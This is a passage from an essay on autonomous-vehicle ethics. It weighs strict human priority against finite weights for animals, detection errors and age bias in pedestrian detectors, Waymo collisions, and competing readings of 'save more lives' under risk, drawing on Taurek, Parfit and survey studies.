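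I think this is a good defence of strict priority as a consistent view, but it doesn't help a manufacturer much. Lee-Stronach suggests looking at particular groups when one of them might bear an unfair burden, and at the total when a risk affects everyone equally. The risk from hard braking probably falls more heavily on motorcyclists than on people in following cars, so a manufacturer would have reason to look at both motorcyclists and the total. If it looks at the total, it has to deal with the 400 injuries again.

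The reason anyone may ignore small risks is also disputed. Lee-Stronach argues that real decision-makers may do so because they cannot attend to every remote possibility, but he acknowledges that this justification might not apply to more capable agents. It doesn't apply to a planner that has already calculated risks of 0.0001 and 0.0005, since leaving them out of the comparison saves almost no computation.

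Smith defends small thresholds on different grounds. He imagines driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive carries a tiny chance of killing someone, and under strict priority that chance overrides any reason to relieve the headache. He concludes that even an ideal reasoner may need to ignore such chances, because a reasoner who took all of them seriously would overlook the value of everything else.

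Smith warns, however, that thresholds make the theory unstable and could at worst cause it to collapse. If a planner treats "serious injury in a rear-end collision" as one outcome, the risk might be above the threshold, but if it treats each combination of seat and impact speed as a separate outcome, every one might be below it, and the planner would ignore the whole risk. The car's behaviour would then depend on how a programmer had divided up the possibilities. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are merely improbable. Planners work with probabilities, so engineers would need a separate measure of how abnormal a crash is. A rear-end collision after hard braking in close traffic does not seem very abnormal, so under such a measure the car might have to take it into account.

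*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) tries to keep absolute priorities within ordinary expected-value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Smith describes the method as giving each additional headache less weight than the one before. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death that counts as 2 therefore outweighs any number of headaches. But the weight of a death is still finite, so a small enough chance of one can count for less than a headache that is sure to happen, and the drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible.

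Applied to cats, this method would let the car brake for a cat even though no number of dead cats could outweigh one serious injury. Suppose the first cat's death counts as half a serious injury, the second as a quarter, and so on. The tenth counts as 1/1,024, which is still enough to justify hard braking in the example, but the eleventh counts as 1/2,048, which is not. If the designers count all the deaths across their fleet, the cars stop braking for cats after the tenth death, perhaps on the first morning. If they restart the count at each encounter, the cars brake every time, and over a million encounters they cause 400 serious injuries to save 650,000 cats, the kind of exchange the method was supposed to prevent.

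Lee-Stronach recognises this difficulty in an example about charity. A donor with $1,000 prefers curing thousands of headaches to a 1% chance of saving a life. When she receives another $1,000, her choice depends on whether she counts the headaches she has already cured. Smith adds that the method values different people's wellbeing differently. In the car's case, one could reasonably object on the eleventh cat's behalf that its life is worth as much as the first cat's.

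Huemer prefers to give every moral reason a finite weight. If breaking a rule for certain has weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. The weight can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and risks then add up correctly whether we consider one encounter or a million. But a large enough number of cats will then outweigh a serious injury, and giving each cat a very small weight will not reassure someone who finds this repugnant.

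That person should also consider how fast the car drives. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 adds some risk to people and saves the passengers only a few minutes. If human safety took strict priority over journey time as well, the car would creep along or stay parked. Designers who accept that risk for the sake of speed already give human safety a finite weight. They can still rank people far above cats, but they need a further reason to accept some risk to people to save passengers time and none to spare a cat. For a fleet, I think Huemer's approach is the most defensible of these, because it is the only one that requires designers to state the trade-off they are making.

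### What should an animal's life count for?

Even if the weight is finite, someone has to decide how large it should be. Peter Singer, probably the best-known critic of treating animals as less important simply because they are not human, argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so a given amount of pain is as bad for a dog as for a person. He accepts that lives can differ in value, because a being that plans for its future may lose more by dying. But his principle makes it very hard to defend a rule that lets a dog die to save a person from a bruise. The rule from Germany's Ethics Commission has this result because it extends the priority of people over animals to any personal injury.

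Strict priority for people is also open to an objection based on fairness. The Ethics Commission wrote its rule against sacrificing the uninvolved with people in mind, but a deer is about as uninvolved as possible. It gains nothing from the road, whereas the driver of the car behind has chosen to use the road and benefits from it. A defender of strict priority could reply that people owe the duty not to sacrifice outsiders only to each other. That reply needs an argument for excluding animals, which the principle of putting people first does not provide.

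Even Tom Regan, who argued that many animals have moral rights, supported a strict priority for people when lives are at stake. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan thought the dog should go overboard, because death takes more from a person than from a dog, and he would have said the same of a million dogs. That priority is as strict as any in a vehicle's planner, but it compares a human death with a dog's death. His reasoning doesn't support killing a dog to spare a person a bruise, because the dog would then lose more than the person.

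Designers could respond by splitting human harm into two levels. The car would first minimise deaths and serious injuries to people, then deaths of animals, and then minor injuries to people and damage to property. This fits the arguments of Singer and Regan better than a single class of "harm to people" and, like the German Act, it emphasises human life. It also makes the rule harder to write, since engineers would have to predict how severe an injury would be, which Gerdes and Thornton hoped to avoid. The problem with the cat would also remain, because the car would still kill it rather than accept a 0.0004 increase in the chance of seriously injuring a person.

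"Animals" is also a crude category. It includes dogs, hedgehogs and wasps, and hardly anyone wants a car to brake for a wasp. The Ethics Commission limited its concern to highly developed animals, which leaves designers to draw a line between a dog and an insect. An animal's death can also harm its owner. A blind person whose guide dog is killed loses much of their independence, but a planner that counts only bodily injury would record no harm to people.

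Strict priority is simple, and people may find it easier to trust a car whose designers have promised never to trade human safety for an animal's. People differ in how much more they value humans than other animals, and a published weight would make those differences explicit. Among Moral Machine visitors, Awad and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in religiosity went with a 0.09 stronger preference for humans, one of the largest differences they found between individuals. People who differ in this way might agree that humans come first and still disagree about how much the cat's death matters. If one designer counts it as a thousandth of a serious injury and another as a two-thousandth, only the first designer's car brakes hard in the example.

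## What must the car recognise for these rules to work?

The cat example left out how the car recognises a cat. Real driving software has to do this from sensor data, and some principles require much more information from the sensors than others.

| Principle | What the car has to recognise | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People before animals | The class of each object | The software labels a crouching child as a dog |
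| People before property | Whether there is a person in or behind an object | The software treats an occupied parked car as empty |
| More lives before fewer | The number of people in each place | The software counts two people standing close together as one |
| No weighing of personal characteristics | Nothing | None in the planner, but the software may overlook some people more often than others |

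### When an animal might be a child

A detector is software that finds objects in sensor data. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain that a pedestrian detector gives each person it finds a confidence score and a bounding box, a rectangle around them in the image. Detectors that handle several kinds of object can score each class. The planner therefore receives something like 0.9 for "animal" and 0.1 for "child", rather than an established fact that an animal is ahead.

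If the software keeps only the label with the highest score, it treats the object as an animal. Under strict priority, the car will then not brake hard if doing so adds any risk to people. One time in ten, it would be failing to brake for a child. The rule therefore needs a threshold score for "child", above which the car treats the object as a possible child even if another label scores higher.

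The invented figures from the cat example give an idea of how low the threshold could be. There, braking hard cut the cat's risk of death by 0.65 and added 0.0004 to the risk of seriously injuring a person. If a child would benefit as much as the cat, braking hard for 1,000 objects with the same score would have these results on average:

| Child score | Children among the 1,000 objects | Children's deaths prevented | Serious injuries added | Needless emergency stops |
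|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 65 | 0.4 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.4 | 999.9 |

An object that scores 0.1 is an easy case, because the car should brake hard at any score above about 1 in 1,600, even if a child's death counted as no worse than a serious injury. This is the same ratio as in the cat example. But an object just above that threshold is an animal about 1,599 times out of 1,600, and passengers might not tolerate so many emergency stops.

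The calculations in the table also depend on the scores being accurate. About a tenth of the objects that score 0.1 should turn out to be children, but neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers can check the accuracy of a 0.1 score with a few hundred examples, but they would need many thousands to tell 0.001 from 0.0001, so they can't reliably set a threshold as low as the calculated one.

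The car does not need to resolve every doubtful label, however. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a car whose onboard software plans in real time and can query a larger, slower model in a data centre. To decide when a query is worth the delay, the method constructs several plausible versions of the scene, varying what an object is and where it is. It plans a trajectory for each version and estimates how much knowing the true version would improve the plan. In a driving simulator, this halved the number of unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals, and the car completed its route more often.

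By this test, the car in the deer example did not need to identify what was on the road, because braking in the lane was safest for its passengers anyway. It does need to distinguish a cat from a toddler, because its designers have programmed it to treat them very differently. This distinction would matter much less if the planner gave equal priority to avoiding every object of that size. Ranking people above animals therefore makes some otherwise harmless recognition errors dangerous.

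### The cat and the dog in San Francisco

Recognition can also fail when the animal is out of the car's view. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a cat named KitKat. Waymo's first statement said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025) later obtained security footage showing the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. Witnesses said he had first sat in front of it for five to eight seconds.

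The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) adds that a woman crouched in front of the car and tried to lure the cat out. He retreated towards the back of the car. Once she had moved out of its path, the car pulled away, and a rear tyre hit him. A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, and pointed out that human drivers can't see the road below their cars either. She said the company had left the woman out of its first statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame.

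The car seems to have followed its rule about people, since it waited until the woman was out of the way. A human driver might have wondered what she was looking for. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that the software probably could not work out that someone peering under a car might mean there was a problem.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, blames a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A driver who saw the cat go under the car would have known it was still there, she told Mission Local, whereas autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". Her diagnosis comes from outside Waymo, which did not answer the newspaper's request for the onboard video and has not said publicly whether the car ever detected the cat in front of it. If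 it did, a simple remedy would be for the car to assume that anything last seen going under it is still there until the sensors detect it again.

On 30 November, another Waymo car hit a dog in the city's Western Addition district. The company told KTVU (*Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*) that its car had "made contact with a small, unleashed dog in the roadway", and later confirmed to the New York Times that the dog had died. A passenger wrote on Reddit that the car kept going while his children screamed and he tried to find a way to stop it. A crash report from the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), appears to describe the same collision. It lists the car's speed as 20 mph and the point of contact as the front right, but doesn't include whether the car had detected the dog.

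After KitKat's death, city supervisor Jackie Fielder prepared a resolution asking California's lawmakers to let counties decide whether to allow autonomous vehicles, according to KQED (2025). Critics of an earlier state bill with a similar aim had warned of a patchwork of local rules. After the dog's death, Waymo promised to examine its data for anything that could have prevented the collision. The company does not appear to have faced legal penalties over either death, according to Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish report from October 2026.

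A car can recognise an animal correctly and still be unable to stop in time. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023) describes a 2023 collision in San Francisco in which, according to Waymo, the system correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact". NHTSA (2026) records a January 2026 collision in Texas in which a Waymo car travelling at 49 mph at three in the morning slowed for a raccoon but still hit it. Waymo writes these reports itself, and they cover only collisions, so they don't show how many animals its cars notice and avoid. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but without comparable mileage and counts for both, these figures don't show whether human drivers or driverless cars are safer for animals.

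Cars that rely on cameras have particular difficulty detecting small animals in the dark. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that Elon Musk made the remark in October 2026 while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night. Musk is selling a rival service, but he acknowledged its weakness. Dagens PS quotes him as saying that Tesla is literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey asphalt in the dark. According to the same report, lidar, which Waymo uses and Musk rejects, generally detects obstacles better at night, and Tesla's robotaxis stop running at 11 p.m.

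### Hidden pedestrians and headcounts

People can also be hidden from view. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's account, reprinted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is accurate, braking removed nearly nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. The collision happened near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles.

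On this account, the software made no recognition error. It would have helped if the software had inferred that a tall vehicle near a school may have a child behind it, and had slowed the car before there was anybody to detect. The rule "people before animals" does not require this, because it ranks only the objects that the car has detected.

Counting pedestrians is harder than detecting one. Detectors often propose several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a later step keeps the best one and discards the rest as duplicates. When two people stand close together, this step can discard the box for one of them. A person may also be entirely hidden behind another. Hölzer concludes that current systems can't always count the people involved accurately. His evidence is a 2021 survey of research on partly hidden pedestrians, which shows that the problem exists but not how often today's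 cars miscount.

The occupants of other vehicles are even harder to count. A car can reliably detect a minibus but be unable to tell whether it holds one person or twelve, because reflections, tinted glass and headrests hide the occupants. A small child in a back seat may not be visible from any angle. The Moral Machine showed its visitors everyone inside each car, but a real planner would have at best a range, such as one to five people, which would limit how it could apply a rule about numbers.

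### Leaving personal characteristics out

German and EU law both ban weighing personal characteristics, and this is the easiest of these principles to obey in the planner. The developer gives the planner each pedestrian's position, speed and object class, but not age, sex or anything else the ban covers. An inspector can then check compliance by reading the list of inputs. A rule that required the car to weigh personal characteristics would be much harder to implement. Hölzer points out that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, so a car programmed to favour the young would often fail to identify them.

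An end-to-end network has no such list to inspect, and the images it takes in include details such as a child's height or an old man's walking stick. In the classical design, too, developers may have a good reason to recognise children, because they are more likely to run into the road without looking. Using age to predict movement and slow down early doesn't value a child's life above an adult's. But the developers have to use the label "child" only for prediction, not in the formula that scores harm. For the object that might be an animal or a child, that formula needs only the probability that it is a person.

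Even if the rules ignore age, the planner can protect only the people the detector has found. Li and colleagues labelled pedestrians by hand for gender and age in 8,311 street images taken from vehicles, then tested eight detectors from published research on the images. They counted a pedestrian as missed if the detector drew no box that overlapped enough with that person. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. They were tested on four sets of images, and the miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. At night, the detectors missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults. They also missed slightly more women than men at night (36.57% against 33.20%), but there was almost no difference by day.

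The finding on skin tone has changed since the study first appeared. In August 2023, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that the detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians, and attributed much of the difference to training images that showed too few people with dark skin. In the revised paper of 2024, the detectors missed on average 30.15% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of dark-skinned ones, a difference of 0.44 percentage points that is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, and the other five showed no significant difference.

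Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported the original result with the same numbers of images and labels as the revised paper, so a larger sample can't explain the change. The researchers have since replaced the 7.5% figure. The revised result doesn't prove that detection is equal, because it rests on 789 labels for dark-skinned pedestrians, all from one American collection of images. The difference for children barely changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

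These miss rates are for detectors using single camera images, so they cannot be applied directly to a robotaxi. Many autonomous vehicles also have lidar and radar, and they scan the scene many times a second. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the average detector would miss a child in ten consecutive images about once in 3,800 attempts. The true chance would be higher, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image is usually small and badly lit in the next. The researchers also left out pedestrians who appeared very small or were largely hidden, who are the hardest to detect.

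Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, told King's College London that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so probably have the same problem. Outsiders can't check, because manufacturers don't publish the details. If she is right, even a short delay in detecting children would matter, because a car at 50 km/h covers almost seven metres in half a second. The car would put children at greater risk than adults even though its planner followed the ban.

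### Physical limits and avoidable bias

Whether anyone is to blame for such a difference depends on its cause. Hölzer separates technical constraints from bias, which comes from the way people design, train or evaluate a system. One technical constraint is that sensors detect small bodies less easily than large ones, a disadvantage engineers can reduce but not remove. Bias can enter through the data, when training images contain too few members of some group, or through the algorithm, when developers tune a model for average performance and never check the results for each group. Hölzer uses "discrimination" only for wrongful unequal treatment, whether or not it is intentional.

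Li and colleagues suggest that size explains the difference for children, since both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. That would make the difference a technical constraint. But on the same images, the detector Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and another, PRNet, missed 61%, so more than half of PRNet's misses must be due to its software or training. Children also made up only 3% of the pedestrians labelled by age, and if they are as rare in training images, the detectors have had few examples to learn from. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image would help to show how much of the difference is due to size.

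Whether a car's failure to recognise something is a constraint or a choice also depends on which sensors the manufacturer fits. No software could have detected the cat KitKat under a car with no sensors there. That was a physical limit for the car, but it resulted from Waymo's decision about equipment, and a toddler could crawl into the same space. Hölzer thinks unequal treatment clearly needs correcting when it results from negligence about foreseeable risks. By that standard, a manufacturer could no longer cite a physical limit once it knew about the danger and could afford a sensor that removed it.

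He leaves policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment to accept. A cap on the difference between groups would be a poor way to set that limit. The difference between children and adults was 21 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 17 for PRNet, so a cap of 18 would ban the first detector and allow the second, which misses more than twice as many children. A manufacturer could also meet the cap by making its detector worse at finding adults. A minimum detection rate for each group would avoid both results. To test for it, developers would need images labelled by age and skin tone, the same characteristics that they keep out of the planner.

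## Why does "save more lives" not tell the car what to do?

A car that detects everyone around it still has to predict what will happen to them. *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* (Lazar and Klein, 2018) raised this as an objection to the Moral Machine as soon as its results came out. Visitors to the website compared outcomes that were sure to happen, such as the car hitting a stroller or killing a dog. A real car may be unsure whether the person ahead is a child or a small adult, whether a collision would kill or only injure, and whether a swerve at high speed would work.

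In Lazar and Klein's example, a car must either crash, killing its elderly passenger, or swerve and kill an infant. From the Moral Machine results we can predict that most people would spare the infant, but not how much more important they think the infant is. Lazar and Klein point out that without knowing this, nobody can weigh a 10% chance of killing the infant against a 50% chance of killing the passenger.

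### Rankings and trade-off rates

As in the earlier example of the dog and the cyclist, the decision depends on how much more one death counts than the other. If the child's death counts three times as much as the pensioner's, the car should put the child at risk, and if it counts ten times as much, the car should protect the child. The two options tie at five times. People who choose three, five or ten would all give the same answer in the Moral Machine.

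In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what a chooser needs in addition to a ranking. They considered someone who can compare any two gambles and whose comparisons never run in a circle. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which one this person prefers. And whenever one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, this person finds some gamble on those two exactly as good as the middle one. They proved that such a person chooses as if each outcome had a number attached, always taking the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. These choices depend on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers, which a ranking doesn't give.

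Researchers could also use the theorem to measure the gaps, by asking people what chance of the child's death would be as bad as the certain death of the pensioner. Someone who answers 20% counts the child's death as five times as bad. Someone who gives the child strict priority has no answer, because they consider any chance of the child's death worse. This breaks the last of the four conditions.

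Lives can be counted, but the people surveyed agreed only that three deaths are worse than one, not that they are three times as bad. They could have said the same if they thought that the second and third deaths in a crash add less than the first, or more. Awad and colleagues measured how often visitors chose to save the larger group as its advantage grew from one extra character to four. Every death in those choices was certain, so the results don't show what risks of death visitors would accept.

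### One emergency, three answers

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h when three pedestrians step into its lane 20 metres ahead. It can brake in the lane, or brake and swerve towards a single pedestrian standing to one side. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The swerving car hits at a higher speed because its tyres share their grip between braking and steering. A tyre can push against the road only so hard in total, and to a good approximation the two uses combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

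(braking force)² + (sideways force)² ≤ (maximum grip)²

If the car uses 80% of its grip to steer, it has 60% left for braking, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. On a dry road, where full braking slows the car by about 8 metres per second every second, a car that only brakes would still be going about 47 km/h after the 20 metres. A car that steers this way would move roughly one lane sideways but would still be going about 63 km/h, with nearly three-quarters more kinetic energy.

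Anyone in the car's way may still jump clear. Suppose braking leaves a 0.6 chance of hitting the three pedestrians, who are walking so close together that the car hits all of them or none. If hit, each dies with probability 0.2. Swerving leaves a 0.6 chance of hitting the single pedestrian, who, if hit, dies with probability 0.5 because the car is moving faster.

"Save more lives" could mean minimising expected deaths, the average number of deaths if the same emergency happened many times. Braking gives 0.6 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.36 expected deaths and swerving gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so under this reading the car should swerve.

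"Save more lives" could also mean that the car should minimise the chance that anyone dies. If the car hits the three pedestrians, all of them survive with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, assuming that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely. At least one therefore dies with probability 0.488. Multiplying by the 0.6 chance of a collision gives about a 0.293 chance of a death if the car brakes. The chance is still 0.30 if it swerves, so on this reading the car should brake.

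The designers could instead minimise the highest risk that any one person faces. Each of the three has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of dying if the car brakes, while the single pedestrian has a 0.30 chance if it swerves. Under this rule, the car should brake, this time by a wide margin.

| What the car minimises | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.36 | 0.30 | Swerve |
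| Chance that anyone dies | 0.293 | 0.30 | Brake |
| Highest individual risk of death | 0.12 | 0.30 | Brake |

In the Moral Machine, these measures could hardly favor different choices. The car was certain to kill everyone it hit, so expected deaths equaled the size of the group, while the chance that anyone died and the highest individual risk were both 1 whatever the car did. A visitor who cared about numbers could express that only by sparing the larger group.

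Over 10,000 emergencies like this one, we should expect braking to cause 3,600 deaths in about 2,930 fatal crashes, and swerving to cause 3,000 deaths in 3,000 fatal crashes. A designer who minimises the chance that anyone dies would choose braking, accepting 600 more deaths to have about 70 fewer fatal crashes. That is hard to defend, because it gives no weight to any death in a crash after the first. If each further death counted even 11% as much as the first, swerving would be the better choice. The result also depends on the assumption that each pedestrian's survival is independent of the others'. If the three always survived or died together, the chance that braking killed anyone would fall to 0.12, although expected deaths would stay at 0.36.

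Engineers often leave out the severity of the crash as well. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) observes that engineering research mostly aims to make collisions less likely and refers to other vehicles as "obstacles", whereas research on dilemmas assumes a collision will happen and focuses on who should be harmed. Braking and swerving both have a 0.6 chance of a collision, so a planner that minimised only that chance would rate them equally and might choose between them on passenger comfort.

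### How small errors change the answer

Even designers who have agreed to minimize expected deaths need accurate probabilities. If the chance of hitting the three pedestrians is really 0.45, braking gives 0.27 expected deaths and the car should brake. The answer changes at 0.5, and engineers would need about a hundred comparable emergencies to tell a true rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence. They can hardly collect that many on the road. Simulations can supply any number of cases, but the results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how quickly pedestrians jump.

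The example also ignores non-fatal injuries. Braking leaves an average of 1.44 people who are hit but survive, against 0.30 for swerving. At a collision probability of 0.6, counting their injuries strengthens the case for swerving. At 0.45, it can change the decision from braking back to swerving. Braking then remains better only if a survivor's injuries count, on average, for less than about 1/26 of a death. Many people who survive being hit at 47 km/h will have broken bones or brain injuries, so some designers would give injuries more weight than that.

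There may also be people the car hasn't detected. Suppose someone might be hidden behind the single pedestrian and would face the same risk. If the chance that someone is there is one in five, swerving and braking both give 0.36 expected deaths. If the chance is higher, the car should brake. The three pedestrians may also run when they see the car coming. If there is more than a 12% chance that one of them runs into the swerving car's path and is hit, with the same 0.5 chance of dying, swerving again loses its advantage. An oncoming driver might swerve too and hit somebody else.

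All these estimates change while the car is moving. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez) cites Heather Roff's view that such vehicles normally make a sequence of decisions, not a single one. In the example, the planner might begin to swerve on an estimate of 0.6 and revise it to 0.45 a tenth of a second later. By then the car has covered two metres and lost some of its braking, and turning back would use more grip. A planner that followed every revision could end up between the two groups without having braked fully or steered clear. Engineers therefore have to decide how much better a new plan must look before the car abandons the old one, and agreeing that the car should save more lives doesn't help them decide this.

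### Should lives be added up at all?

Better sensors would narrow the estimates, but they wouldn't help choose between the three measures. That choice depends on why saving more people is better, and Lazar and Klein complain that surveys like the Moral Machine cannot reveal this. Many people would answer that more deaths are a greater loss. Taurek (1977) denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?*, where he held that, in a choice between saving one stranger and saving five others, the number of people gives no reason to save the five without some special obligation.

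Taurek asked anyone who thinks five deaths are worse than one to say for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose no more by dying than the one stranger would, and no single person would lose five lives. He also argued that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He proposed giving each person an equal chance of being saved, for instance by tossing a coin.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that people who add up pains think many small pains may together be as bad as one large pain, not that they are the same thing. A person might reasonably decide that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than a single migraine, and the comparison means the same when fifty people have one headache each. C. S. Lewis had argued that when two people in a room have toothache there is no double pain, because nobody feels it. Parfit replies that one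 could just as well say that pains add up only if somebody feels them all at a single moment. No amount of suffering would then matter much, since people hardly mind even intense pain if it is short enough.

Taurek also argues that if the one stranger, whom Parfit calls David, could choose, he could permissibly save his own life rather than the other five, and so a third person may save David too. Parfit objects that David's permission is to favour *himself*, and that it doesn't pass to others. If it did, then because a man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, we could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Similarly, a driver may be entitled to protect herself in a crash, but it doesn't follow that a manufacturer may protect her at the expense of more people outside the car.

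Taurek and Parfit both appeal to equality. Taurek thought that a policy of saving the many fails to show equal concern for each person's survival, while Parfit thought that more people count for more because each person has equal weight. Giving each side an equal chance becomes harder to accept as the numbers grow. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, applies Taurek's view to a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, where each side would get a fifty-fifty chance. Sanders explains that the coin toss only stands for a procedure that recognises what each individual could lose. He concludes that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

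Even if the number of people saved matters, a coin toss could have some value. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, imagines one group of 1,000,000 and another of 1,000,001, and suggests that giving everyone an equal chance may matter more in that case than saving one extra life. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends a compromise in which each group's chance of being saved is proportional to its size. If a car could save either three pedestrians or one, the three would have a three-in-four chance.

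A car could hold such a lottery, because software can draw random numbers. If the car in the example swerved in two emergencies out of seven and braked in the other five, all four pedestrians would face the same risk of death, about 8.6%. That is lower than the 12% that each of the three faces when the car always brakes, so anyone who wants to minimise the highest individual risk should prefer this lottery to braking. Expected deaths would be about 0.34, and pedestrians would share the road with cars whose behaviour in an emergency nobody could predict.

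The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work provides a more systematic defence of concern for the highest individual risk. As Otsuka explains, Scanlon holds that whether a moral principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it, so people cannot pool their objections. The single pedestrian can object to a 30% risk, while nobody in the group of three can object to a risk above 12%. But Scanlon also wanted to explain why we should normally save the greater number. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes his later admission that this explanation was the part of his book that seemed to him "least satisfactory".

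The strength of an individual's objection also depends on when we measure the risk. Germany's Ethics Commission considered the moment of programming, when nobody knows who the victims will be. Suppose four people will be involved, three in a group and one alone, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always brakes, each person has a three-quarters chance of being in the group and facing a 12% risk of death, so their overall risk is 9%. If it always swerves, each has a one-quarter chance of being alone and facing a 30% risk, so their overall risk is 7.5%. At this point, all four should want the car to swerve, and minimizing the highest individual risk gives the same answer as minimizing expected deaths. This agreement depends, as the Commission's argument did, on everyone facing equal chances.

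Parfit's replies justify a manufacturer in counting lives, particularly when its policy will apply to thousands of emergencies, but they don't show that it should count only expected deaths. Parfit allows that we may give priority to whoever would be worst off, which is one reason to spare a single person a great harm even if many others then suffer much smaller harms. A designer who shared that concern might give some extra weight to the single pedestrian's 30%, and would need to decide how much.

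### Does it matter who was already in danger?

The Ethics Commission did not explain who counts as already in danger, but many people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to leave others in a danger they already face. In the example, braking leaves the three pedestrians in danger, while swerving endangers the single pedestrian. Even a small moral difference between the two would change the decision. If deaths the car causes by swerving count more than 1.2 times as much as deaths in its lane, the car should brake, because 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. Someone who accepts that weighting could still want the car to swerve to save thirty people.

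Survey evidence is mixed on whether people want the car to stay on course. Visitors to the Moral Machine only weakly preferred this. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study in which Björn Meder, Nadine Fleischhut and Nina-Carolin Krumnau asked people how a car should behave when a collision threatens. The study's title reports "a preference for defaults" under risk and uncertainty. If people favor a default more when they are unsure what will happen, surveys that present outcomes as certain would underestimate how much they object to swerving.

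A rule that depends on who is already in danger also needs to define the course the car would otherwise have followed. A runaway trolley would follow its rails, but a car has to steer to stay in its lane on a bend, so holding the wheel still could take it into a group on the pavement who were in no danger a second earlier. The planner also replaces its trajectory many times a second. If "already in danger" means being in the path of the latest trajectory, the single pedestrian counts as already in danger once the car begins to swerve towards them, and the rule then favours continuing the swerve. Designers could instead use the lane as the reference, but a junction or car park may not have one.

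The distinction is even less clear once probabilities are included. The single pedestrian was never perfectly safe, because a car passing at 80 km/h always has some chance of going out of control. And the three in the lane have a 40% chance of escaping if the car brakes. A planner could compare each person's risk before and after a manoeuvre and give extra weight to increases, but someone would have to set that weight, which is another trade-off rate.

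### Asking people about chances

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked 1,011 Americans about risk directly in three online studies. Each participant judged one dilemma. Of those given the standard trolley problem, 92% thought it right to sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% thought so.

This result counts against two of the three measures. With a 1% chance of escape, there is a 99% chance that someone dies if the trolley stays on its track, while diverting it makes a death certain. The highest risk to any one person is also 99% if the trolley stays and 100% if it is diverted. Anyone minimising either measure would have left the trolley alone, and hardly anyone did. Some people may have treated 99% and 100% as the same, so the larger changes in the next study are more informative.

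In a trolley problem, Krügel and Uhl gave the five people on the track a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of surviving if the trolley was not diverted. The share of participants who would sacrifice one person to save the five fell gradually as that chance rose, to 49% when it was 80%. At 80%, diverting the trolley causes one certain death and leaving it causes an average of 5 × 0.2 = 1 death, so we should expect an even split from people who care only about minimising expected deaths. But at 50%, leaving it causes an average of 2.5 deaths, so such people should all have chosen to divert it, and not all participants did. Some evidently gave weight to the chance that everyone would survive.

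The third study was closer to ordinary driving. An empty self-driving car approached a narrowing of the road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The single worker always faced a 1.0% chance of an accident, while the group faced 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%, depending on the version. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk, and this share fell as the group's risk fell, almost exactly as it had with the trolley. Participants' judgements changed smoothly, not abruptly as critics of trolley problems had suspected they would when risk was introduced. This suggests that a trade-off rate is at least the right kind of thing to look for.

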